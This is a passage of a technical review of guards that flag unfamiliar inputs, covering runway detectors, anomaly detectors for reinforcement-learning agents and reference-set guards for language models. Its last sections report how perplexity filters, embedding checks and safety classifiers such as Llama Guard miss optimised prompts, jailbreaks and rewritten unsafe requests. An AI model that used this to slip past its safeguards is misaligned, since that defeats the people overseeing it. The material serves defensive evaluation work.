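2. It removes the 512 directions in which those activations vary most, which contain most of the information that separates the categories.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th-closest reference image of the predicted category.
4. It converts the distance and the confidence to percentiles and combines them, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

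The combined score matched or beat confidence on the main measure in 382 of 385 combinations of networks and altered or unusual images. The gains were larger where confidence predicted errors poorly. For two versions of one network, the combined score raised the AUROC for errors by 0.42 percentage points in the version with the weaker confidence score and by 0.08 in the other. These improvements are small, but the method needs no retraining.

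### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested how such checks work together on their runway detector. They applied three in sequence:

1. The first was the landing cone, which stood in for the operational design domain.
2. The second checked whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges were within the usual ranges for the training images.
3. The third ran after the detector and checked its activations against boxes drawn around those from correct detections.

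The researchers counted the detector's output for an image as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the runway's outline too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. In the table below, the second and third columns give shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Checks | Wrong images stopped | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
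|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Landing cone and activations | 7.4% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the checks rejected 41% of all images and stopped nearly half of the errors. Rejecting that many images at random would have stopped 41% of the errors. Among the images that passed, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The activation check alone achieved most of that improvement while rejecting only 11% of the images.

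The overlap between the three checks gives little sign that each specialises in a different kind of error. Together they stopped errors on 9.7% of images, slightly less than the roughly 10.2% expected if each had caught its share of the errors independently of the others. Dario and colleagues call the checks complementary because the combined total was nearly the sum of their separate catches, but independent checks would have come slightly closer to that sum. The researchers also conclude that the checks reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

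Their second experiment better supports checking the input. They left the flight data unchanged but corrupted the images, so the landing cone could not help. The table shows three of the 15 corruptions, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Wrong without checks | Image properties: wrong stopped / good rejected | Activations: wrong stopped / good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
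| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |

The image-property check rejected every image with the strongest noise, which was sensible because the detector was nearly always wrong on them. It also rejected almost every foggy image, although the detector was still right on 71% of those. The fog rejections followed the specification, which limited the detector to clear weather, but most of them blocked a correct answer.

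By contrast, the blur nearly doubled the detector's errors, but the image-property check rejected only 19% of the blurred images, about the same share as for the uncorrupted ones.

The activation check missed most errors in all three cases. It examines the activations behind each detection, so it may have little to work with when the detector finds no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend first removing clearly unfamiliar images, then using the activation check on the rest.

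### Checking for the features that the task needs

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, propose a different check on activations. Their network locates the four corners of a runway, and their guard checks whether the network has detected the kinds of features it needs to locate them. They use "out-of-model-scope" for an image that lacks those features, whereas Guérin and colleagues use it for any image the model gets wrong.

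The network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 activations. The researchers built the guard in four steps:

1. They found 512 patterns of activation such that a combination of only eight gives a good approximation of any patch.
2. They sorted the patterns using images from a flight simulator and three sources based on satellite imagery. Patterns that appeared about equally often in all four counted as content, such as runway edges and markings. The half that varied most between sources counted as style, such as colours and textures.
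3. They checked which patterns the network relied on to locate the corners. About 82% of its reliance was on content.
4. They fitted a formula that estimates the probability that an image contains what the network needs:

*p* = σ(*b* + *β*₁*a*₁ + … + *β*₅₁₂*a*₅₁₂), with *b* ≤ 0 and every *β*_j ≥ 0.

Here *a*_j is 1 if pattern *j* appears in a summary of the patches that the network used most, and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts the total to a probability, and a total of zero gives 0.5. An image with none of the patterns therefore gets a probability of at most 0.5, and each pattern found can only raise it. Unlike a distance score, this guard tests for positive evidence that the network can do its task. An engineer can also see which patterns were missing.

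The guard needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those were content patterns. It distinguished images with a runway from images without one at an AUROC of 0.96. The images without a runway were crops from the same photographs that left all four corners of the runway outside the frame.

That result is promising, but the test was narrow. The researchers fitted the formula using examples of both kinds of crop, so the test covered only a type of failure that the guard had been fitted to detect. The division into content and style also depends on how varied the four sources are. If all of them show clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear sky would count as content, even though a runway can appear without a clear sky.

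The test also covered only images on which the task was impossible, so Valentin and colleagues did not establish whether their guard would catch ordinary errors on images with a visible runway. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4, because it did much worse on some images, including ones in which something partly hid the runway. In a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues recommend using the guard alongside conventional OOD checks.

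## How does a guard recognise a situation unknown to a learned agent?

A robot's next camera image depends on how the robot just moved, whereas a chest X-ray does not depend on how a classifier labelled the previous one. The robot's guard therefore has to check inputs that the robot helps to produce.

Engineers often train robots and game-playing programs by reinforcement learning. At each step, the program, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing. Nobody tells the agent which action is best, as Fraunhofer IKS's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) explains. Over many attempts, called episodes, it has to find a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns a high reward. The finished policy returns an action for any state, even an unfamiliar one.

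### Why a reference set suits an agent less well

Engineers usually collect the reference set by running the trained agent, so it covers only the situations that the agent's policy leads to. A policy helps to generate its own future inputs, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out. If engineers retrained a delivery robot to drive at 2 metres per second instead of 1, a guard with the old reference set would flag nearly every speed reading, although nothing in the building had changed. A state can also be unfamiliar because the agent never explored that part of its environment in training, as *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) notes.

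Errors can also build up. A wrong turn takes a robot somewhere less familiar, where its next action is more likely to be wrong. If a deviation from the usual path grows by 5% at every step, it is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. A guard that raises an alarm only once the observations look strange may therefore be too late.

The hardest changes to detect are often those in the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine how a state and an action lead to the next state. A robot's joints may wear or its load may get heavier while every observation stays within its usual range.

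### One worn joint and three kinds of score

Consider a robot joint in which friction removes 10% of the speed at every step and the motor adds the commanded amount *a*:

next speed = 0.9 × speed + *a*.

A command of 0.2 keeps the joint at a speed of 2. Then wear doubles the friction, so the joint keeps only 80% of its speed at each step. With the same command, its next speed is 1.8.

A score for single observations cannot detect this. The joint often passes through 1.8 when it speeds up or slows down, so the reading is inside the bounds and close to many reference examples.

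A transition score is computed from the state, the action and the next state together. Engineers use the reference data to fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Here it predicts 2.0, so its error is 0.2. If its errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, this one is ten standard deviations from zero.

A guard sometimes needs the action as well as the observations to detect a fault. Suppose the policy takes recent speeds into account and raises its command to 0.4, which brings the speed back to 2. The observations are then 2, 2, 2, exactly as before the wear, so no check on observations alone can find the fault. The model predicts 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 = 2.2, so its error is again 0.2.

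Scoring several consecutive steps together helps when each step is only slightly off. If friction removes 11% of the speed instead of 10%, the prediction error at a speed of 2 is only 0.02, which is ordinary for a single step. But the errors all have the same sign, so averaging doesn't cancel them out. The average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of about 0.006, so ten errors of 0.02 put the average about three standard deviations from zero.

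None of the three scores can find the fault while the joint stands still, because friction has no effect at a speed of zero.

A situation can also be unknown to an agent because an opponent has changed strategy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) designed a guard for an agent that defends a simulated computer network. An attacker might switch from working through the network one section at a time to heading straight for the most important server. The agent can observe only the effects of the attacker's actions. Because the network has distinct states rather than continuous measurements, the guard estimates how likely each next state was in training, given the current state and the agent's action. It flags any transition whose probability is below a threshold.

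### Predicting the next state

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a transition score called PEDM, which later studies use as a standard of comparison. It works as follows:

1. Five neural networks each predict a probability distribution for the next state, based on the current state and action.
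2. The guard draws 200 possible next states from each distribution, or 1,000 in all.
3. After the action, it measures the average squared difference between each of these and the state that actually followed.
4. It uses the smallest of the 1,000 differences as the anomaly score.

The score is therefore low if any of the possibilities is close to what happened. Using the spread of the predictions instead was no better than guessing on two of the four machines tested, probably because the networks often made similar wrong predictions with high confidence.

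The four simulated machines were a cart that balances a pole, a running robot and two robot arms called Pusher and Reacher. At a random moment in each episode, the researchers changed the mass of the machine's parts, changed its commands or pushed it. The table shows the AUROC for severe changes, of up to 100% of the original values.

| Score | Cart and pole | Running robot | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
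| Nearest neighbours, states only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, whole transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

As with the worn joint, the cart's actions no longer had their usual effects, but its policy counteracted even severe changes so well that the reward fell by only 2%. The cart stayed in familiar states, so a check on states could detect little.

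PEDM barely detected changes of about 1%, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.58. These changes reduced the reward by at most 1%, so the researchers considered the misses tolerable. More surprisingly, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.27 on the cart, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each episode began with a brief phase before the pole was steady. These early states were rare in the reference data and got high anomaly scores, but the researchers had labelled them normal because they came before the change.

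### Noise that persists from step to step

Dust on a camera lens distorts many successive images in the same way. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier tests neglected such faults because they used either constant changes or noise that was independent at every step. They generated persistent noise with a formula such as

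*Y*_t = *φY*_(t−1) + *ε*_t,

where *ε*_t is fresh random noise and *φ* sets how much of the previous value remains. With *φ* = 0.95, a high value tends to stay high for many steps. The researchers first trained each agent with independent noise. At a random moment in each test episode, they made the noise persistent while aiming to keep its magnitude the same. A guard therefore had to detect a change in the order of the readings.

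The DEXTER detector examines the last ten observations. For each quantity, it computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest turns each quantity's statistics into a score, and DEXTER averages the scores over all quantities.

A simpler detector did slightly better. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value, *x*_w, is to the earlier ones:

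*k* = *s* × exp(−((*x*_w − *x*₁)² + … + (*x*_w − *x*_(w−1))²)/*σ*²),

where *s* and *σ* are settings. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table gives average AUROCs, calculated from 12 tests of each kind on the cart and Reacher.

| Detector | Persistent noise in the observations | Persistent noise in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.62 | 0.57 |
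| DEXTER | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| DEEDEE | 0.86 | 0.79 |

DEEDEE beat PEDM in 11 of the 12 tests with noisy observations and in all 12 with noisy dynamics. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why it can detect persistence without measuring correlation over time, but a short calculation suggests that it can because persistent noise changes both of its statistics a great deal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten independent values has a standard deviation of 0.32. With *φ* = 0.95 and the same overall magnitude, it is 0.92, because the values no longer cancel out. The sum of squared differences in the second statistic falls from an average of 18 to about 4.

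Neither window detector replaces a prediction model. For severe changes of the 2023 kind on Reacher, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.89 and DEEDEE's was 0.68. On the cart and Reacher, Nasvytis and colleagues found that PEDM did better than DEXTER on nine of the ten severe changes, while DEXTER did better on nine of the ten minor ones. They suggest combining the two.

In that comparison, DEXTER's AUROC on the cart was higher for minor changes (0.72 to 0.76) than for severe ones (0.55 to 0.71). Larger changes should be easier to detect, so something other than the change itself may have affected the scores.

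### Harmless and dangerous changes

A change in the environment matters most if it leads to harm, and people may guess wrongly which changes will. Fraunhofer IKS describes an agent that has learned to stack cubes. The agent can handle a bigger cube, even though it is new, but not a sphere. In the 2024 experiment by Haider and colleagues, which used a different task, the bigger object was the greater problem.

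Their simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and move it to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. It succeeded in 14 of 100 episodes with a box twice as large in each dimension, and in 56 of 100 with a sphere. The researchers counted an episode as dangerous if the object fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

The first evaluation compared three guards in the usual way, by labelling every step in a changed environment as anomalous. A nearest-neighbour check on single states and PEDM both had an average AUROC of 0.90, and a network that predicts sequences of states had 0.89, so there was little reason to prefer one guard over another.

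The researchers then tested whether the alarms would have prevented harm. They replayed each dangerous episode, freezing the arm earlier and earlier until the object no longer fell. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last moment at which freezing the arm would still have prevented the fall. They set each alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from normal episodes. The last two columns of the table give results for nearest neighbours and PEDM, in that order.

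| Change | Dangerous episodes in 100 | Preventable by freezing | Dangerous episodes with a timely alarm | Other episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 52 | 51 | 83% / 98% | 100% / 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 10% / 43% | 40% / 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 58% / 81% | 97% / 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 92% / 75% | 86% / 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 18% / 29% | 100% / 100% |

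On average, PEDM raised a timely alarm in 65% of dangerous episodes, but it also raised one in 81% of the episodes without a dangerous fall. It detected changes but not whether they would cause harm. With the moving box, freezing the arm would have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls, so even a perfect guard could have scored no more than 40%.

The heavy box was hard to detect for the same reason as friction in a joint at rest. The observations contained positions and movements but not weight, so nothing was unusual until the arm touched the box. PEDM detected it better than nearest neighbours did because it compared the box's movement with the command. Nearest neighbours did better when the box started near the edge of the table, where the position was unusual but the physics had not changed.

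Checking every step contributes to the false-alarm problem, because even a 1% false-alarm rate per step adds up over an episode. Raising the threshold would reduce these alarms but also delay the useful ones.

### When scores rise without a fault

The 2023 study and the two studies of persistent noise introduced a fault partway through an episode and compared scores before and after it. This is a weakness because an agent is usually doing something different late in an episode. If a spacecraft is harder to predict near the ground than high above it, its score will rise as it lands even without a fault, and the rise will look like successful detection. The unsettled start of the cart's episodes, by contrast, made detectors look worse than they were.

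Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, to remove this effect. For every episode with a fault, the benchmark includes another with the same random seed and no fault. It compares the two episodes' scores at step 300, a method called matched-time evaluation.

They tested eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that fires its engines to land. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 by the old method but only 0.54 by the new one. When the researchers labelled the later part of normal flights as faulty, this detector still had an AUROC of 0.81, although there was no fault to detect. PEDM had the highest average, which fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

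The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for seven of the faults. Each fault began at step 166 of 500, which left 334 steps to raise an alarm. A delay of 334 means the detector never raised one.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
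| Engine control stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Exaggeration that grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Exaggeration only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

Kernel density scores each observation on its own, yet it was the best detector of a stuck engine control, because the fault soon took the spacecraft to unfamiliar places. Delayed readings were much harder to detect, because each was a genuine reading from a few moments earlier.

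PEDM ranked faulty steps well but raised alarms very late. Its threshold was the highest score on the normal validation data, and most faulty steps scored below that. The 2023 paper by Haider and colleagues had already found this rule too strict for the running robot, whose long episodes contained more extreme errors. For exaggerated movements, a guard based on window statistics would be much safer than PEDM on a real spacecraft. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.899, but it raised its first alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

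These results come from one environment and one trained policy, so they demonstrate the method better than they rank the detectors.

### An idea that failed a stricter test

In November 2026, the same researchers published a larger study with a new detector. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, started from a problem with prediction errors. A large error may mean that something is wrong, or just that this kind of movement is always hard to predict. They hoped to separate the two by also predicting backwards. Their detector, ACTI, computes

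*i*_t = log *q*_f(*s*_(t+1) | *s*_t, *a*_t) − log *q*_r(*s*_t | *s*_(t+1), *a*_t).

The first term measures how well a forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The second measures how well a reverse model recovers the current state from the next state and the same action. If a normal movement is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel out.

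ACTI then measures how many standard deviations this difference is from its normal average at the same step of an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. It therefore combines a transition score with a window.

The researchers compared 15 detectors in six environments and trained ten separate policies for each. They chose the strength of every fault by its effect on the recorded data before they tested any detector, so they could not favour their own. Only four faults met their criteria in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck control. On these, ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. ACTI took 1.7 microseconds per transition, while PEDM took 222.

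To test whether the backward prediction helped, the researchers also built a version with only the forward model, keeping the same network size, comparison with normal steps and averaging. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, which was not a statistically significant difference. It did significantly better on a related measure of precision and raised alarms about two steps sooner. The backward model added nothing useful, and the researchers recommend the forward-only version.

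The improvement came from simpler parts. At a medium fault strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040 but delayed alarms by about four steps. Comparing each score with normal scores from the same step, rather than from all steps, added 0.009 and made alarms 16 steps earlier.

Including the action added only 0.010, although it was decisive for the worn joint. The researchers suggest the gain was small because their agents nearly always took the same action in the same state, so the state already revealed the action. The benefit may be larger for agents that act less predictably.

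The main comparison also provides little evidence about changed dynamics, because three of its four faults altered only the recorded readings. The last three columns of the table below give results for faults that qualified only in some environments. Acrobot is a jointed pendulum that an agent must swing upwards.

| Score | Four common faults | Changed dynamics, LunarLander | Changed dynamics, Acrobot | Delayed readings, LunarLander |
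|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single observations (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Windows (DEXTER) | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Transitions (one prediction network) | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Transitions and windows (ACTI) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Single observations, which did fairly well on the common faults, were almost useless when the dynamics changed. No score detected delayed readings reliably.

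Alarms came much sooner than in the July study, after an average of 11 steps for ACTI and 12.5 for PEDM. But the researchers had set most thresholds to flag 5% of normal steps. A guard that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average, so frequent false alarms are a large part of why the delays were short.

The study also casts doubt on gains reported earlier. In a pilot that used one policy and the old before-and-after comparison, including the action appeared to raise the AUROC by about 0.09, nine times the gain in the main study. Eight of the 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, responded significantly to imaginary faults in normal episodes. DEXTER did not, so a rise in scores over time may not explain its odd results on the cart, although the cart was not one of the study's six environments.

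Large differences in the older studies may well be real, since PEDM kept most of its advantage under matched-time evaluation in LunarLander. Small differences are much less certain. For example, DEEDEE's average lead over DEXTER on noisy observations was 0.05, less than the 0.08 by which the pilot overstated the value of including the action.

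## Can a reference set guard a language model?

A language model accepts any text, and its developers train it on a vast collection of writing. A company that deploys the model usually has no access to that collection, so it cannot measure how far a request is from the training data. Access might not help much, because the collection covers so many subjects, including recipes, tax law and computer code, that almost every request resembles something in it.

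Guarding a language model with a reference set is manageable when the model has a narrow task. A bank can collect a few thousand questions that customers have asked its assistant and flag requests unlike them as out-of-scope. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models with a specific role refuse requests outside it on their own, and even the strongest fell far short of reliable. But the check needs a defined scope, and Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) note in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* that "off-topic" means little for an assistant that may chat about anything.

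A request can also be on-topic and still unwanted. For example, a question about hiding money from the tax office may closely resemble ordinary questions about accounts. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish whether an assistant's documents can answer a question from whether the assistant should answer it, and each needs its own check.

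### Bounds and perplexity

The bank could accept only English text of 5 to 500 characters that contains no program code. These bounds take almost no computation to check and would stop someone from pasting in a whole book. They would also reject a genuine complaint longer than 500 characters. Because they don't check the topic, they would accept "Write me a Python program that sorts a list", which is 43 characters of plain English.

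There is little evidence on how well such bounds work alone. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that surface measurements such as length and complexity did not identify the unsafe conversations in their benchmark.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability *p*_i to each token, based on those before it. For *n* tokens,

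perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_n)/*n*).

If every token in a request has a probability of 1/5, the request's perplexity is 5. The guard raises an alarm when a request's perplexity is higher than that of nearly all the reference requests.

The method became popular as a defence against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to manipulate a model. These prompts often look like gibberish. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) credits two 2023 papers, one by Alon and Kamfonas and one by Jain and colleagues, with observing that such prompts tend to have high perplexity, but adds that harmless technical or multilingual prompts can too. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter should work only on attacks that do not read as human language, and may raise many false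 alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. The request for a Python program is fluent English, so it would probably pass the filter.

Averaging over the whole text can also hide a short anomaly. Suppose 90 tokens of a request each have a probability of 1/5 and the other 10 each have a probability of 1/1,000. The 10 unlikely tokens raise the perplexity only from 5 to about 8.5, which may be within the normal range. Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in conversations where only a few tokens were unusual. A guard can instead compute perplexity over a short sliding window. If the 10 unlikely tokens are adjacent, a 10-token window covering them would have a perplexity of 1,000.

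### Comparing what requests mean

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A guard can use the nearest-neighbour check on those lists. If every list is scaled to length 1, the distance between two lists is √(2 − 2*c*), where *c* is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

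Suppose 95% of the bank's known-good requests have a similarity of at least 0.9 to another request in the reference set, so the bank uses 0.9 as its threshold. The similarities below are invented.

| New request | Closest reference request | Similarity | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write me a Python program that sorts a list" | "Can I download a list of my payments?" | 0.20 | 1.26 | Correct alarm |
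| "The hole in the wall swallowed my plastic" | "The cash machine kept my card" | 0.55 | 0.95 | False alarm |
| "Which shares should I buy with my savings?" | "Which savings account should I choose?" | 0.75 | 0.71 | Accepted |

The customer who lost a card has an ordinary banking problem but describes it in unusual words. The bank can fix this by adding the request to the reference set. The question about shares is harder to fix. If the assistant must not give investment advice, the check should reject the question, but a threshold strict enough to do so would also reject many more genuine customers.

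*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) presents a more elaborate guard of this kind, which uses a small embedding model to represent each request as 384 numbers.

1. It sorts the known requests by intent, meaning what the user wants, such as to replace a card, and divides each intent into two clusters.
2. It gives each cluster a radius *r* = *μ* + *λσ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's requests to its centre. The distance gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within the cluster.
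3. It divides a new request's distance to each centre by that cluster's radius, and raises an alarm if even the smallest result is above 1.

The researchers tested it on Banking77 (13,083 banking questions with 77 intents), StackOverflow (20,000 short technical texts with 20 intents) and CLINC150 (22,500 requests with 150 intents). They treated some intents as in scope and the rest as out of scope. The table gives F1 for detecting out-of-scope requests. The last column gives the F1 that a guard would get by flagging every request, if all intents were equally common.

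| Intents in scope | Banking77 | StackOverflow | CLINC150 | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.882 | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.865 | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.40 |

An F1 score of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks when three-quarters of the requests are out of scope. The scores fall as more intents come into scope, partly because out-of-scope requests become rarer, which lowers F1 even for an equally good guard.

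The researchers also used out-of-scope examples to choose *λ*, which helped the guard. *DROID* (2025) trained its detector on such examples, yet its F1 on Banking77 was similar, falling from about 0.94 to between 0.86 and 0.88.

The choice of embedding model made a much larger difference. When Xu and colleagues replaced theirs with a general language model six times as large, F1 fell from 0.865 to 0.554 on Banking77 with 75% of intents in scope.

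### Strange topics and strange wording

A guard can also use the language model's own activations. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted several scores to the activations at one layer and set each threshold using only in-scope text. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on both in-scope and out-of-scope text. The table shows the share of new texts that each guard flagged.

| In-scope text | New text | Should the guard flag it? | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Trained classifier |
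|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Sentences from a translation data set | Yes | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | Yes | 92% | 67% | 94% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a test of inference | Yes | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | Yes | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases of in-scope requests | No | 100% | 73% | 13% |
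| Film-review sentences | More film-review sentences | No | 5% | 5% | 6% |

On the banking data, the Mahalanobis distance check accepted 82% of the requests with the wrong intent and rejected every in-scope request in new wording. The activations reflected a request's wording more clearly than the customer's intent.

The paraphrase result may overstate the problem. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote all 500 paraphrases, so the guard may have detected that model's style. Customers with unusual phrasing would not all write in the same style.

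The newsgroup result has a different cause. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84, so it was usually larger for the new text than for the newsgroup posts, but none of the new text crossed the threshold. Newsgroup posts vary a great deal, and the most unusual ones probably pushed the threshold too high.

Xu and colleagues got far better results on Banking77, although they did not test reworded requests. Their guard used a separate boundary for each intent, while the Mahalanobis distance used a single ellipse for all 38. This difference cannot fully explain the gap, because nearest neighbours can fit data of any shape and still caught only 9%. The activations probably separated the intents poorly, which fits the large effect of changing the embedding model.

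### Questions from real users

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested guards for a chatbot that answers questions about COVID-19 vaccines. A Mahalanobis distance on embeddings was 99% accurate at separating vaccine questions from questions about other subjects. Its accuracy fell to 76% on 201 questions from a real attack on the chatbot by users of the online forum 4chan. That may be no better than flagging every question, because most of the 201 were off-topic. Three of the other methods scored exactly 76.6%, which is the accuracy they would get by flagging every question if 154 were off-topic.

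The researchers then ran a test with 150 on-topic questions and 150 from 4chan. A guard they had trained on vaccine questions and artificial attacks caught 48 of the off-topic questions (32%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the on-topic ones (11%). When they asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to judge the questions, it caught 89 (59%) and wrongly flagged 24 (16%). The small guard took about 26 millionths of a second per question once the embedding was available, while GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds.

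GPT-4o had also reworded all 150 on-topic questions, so the small guard's 16 false alarms suggest that new wording doesn't always do as much damage as it did in the activation test. But this guard was trained with off-topic examples, which a pure reference-set guard does not have.

Tests on real requests are still small. *Fence* (2026) tested guards against off-topic requests on 154 acceptable and 46 unacceptable user queries, so each unacceptable query changes the detection rate by about two percentage points.

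### Guards that know what they are looking for

Most commercial guards are classifiers that developers train on labelled examples of acceptable and unwanted text. A reference-set guard needs no unwanted examples, so a deployer can build one before anyone misuses the system. But a trained classifier can learn which differences matter and ignore harmless ones, such as unusual wording.

In an early direct comparison, a trained classifier caught more off-topic requests than similarity checks did. In 2024, Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write descriptions of assistants, with on-topic and off-topic requests for each. On 17,201 test pairs, a threshold on the similarity between description and request caught 42% of off-topic requests. A nearest-neighbour check with three examples of each kind caught 63%, and the best trained classifier caught 99%. The classifier had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote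 both its training and test examples, and the similarity checks had only a description and a handful of examples to work with, much less than a full reference set.

Classifiers do much worse on kinds of misuse they weren't trained on. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. It caught 72% of 100 unsafe requests in plain language, but only 12% to 50% after the researchers rewrote them in three unfamiliar formats. The researchers' own guard, which used a Mahalanobis distance, caught 95.5% of unfamiliar attacks, but they had trained it on other attacks as examples of outliers.

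Feng and colleagues measured what a reference set adds to a classifier. They trained a classifier on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested it on seven kinds of unsafe conversation left out of training. They also fitted a perplexity score and a Mahalanobis distance to the safe conversations and added these to the classifier's score. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

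| Guard | Known kinds of failure caught | Seven new kinds caught, on average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The gain was largest for jailbreaks, requests worded to make a model break its rules, where detection rose from 46% to 70% with both scores. In another set of models, a small classifier with both scores caught 29.9% of the new kinds on average, slightly more than the 28.5% that a classifier about 20 times its size caught on its own. None of the four guards in the table caught more than 9% of the conversations with insecure code or deception about software tools. The guards also read the model's replies, and in three of the seven kinds only the reply was unusual, so a guard that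 reads only inputs could not be expected to catch those.

The Swahili conversations were translations of ordinary safe ones. A deployer who used the Mahalanobis distance would have blocked nearly every Swahili speaker while the false-alarm rate on familiar text stayed at 1%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the overall detection rate. But someone must first notice that the reference data leaves out a group of users.

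Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make the strongest case for using safe examples alone. They fitted a guard to about 40,000 harmless requests. The guard uses three embedding models and measures how each new text relates to its neighbours. The table shows each guard's false-alarm rate when it catches 95% of the unwanted text. PolyGuard is another trained safety classifier.

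| Unwanted text | Safe examples only | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive social-media posts (OffensEval) | 2% | 70% | 53% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 17% | 75% | 67% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 59% | 36% | 65% |
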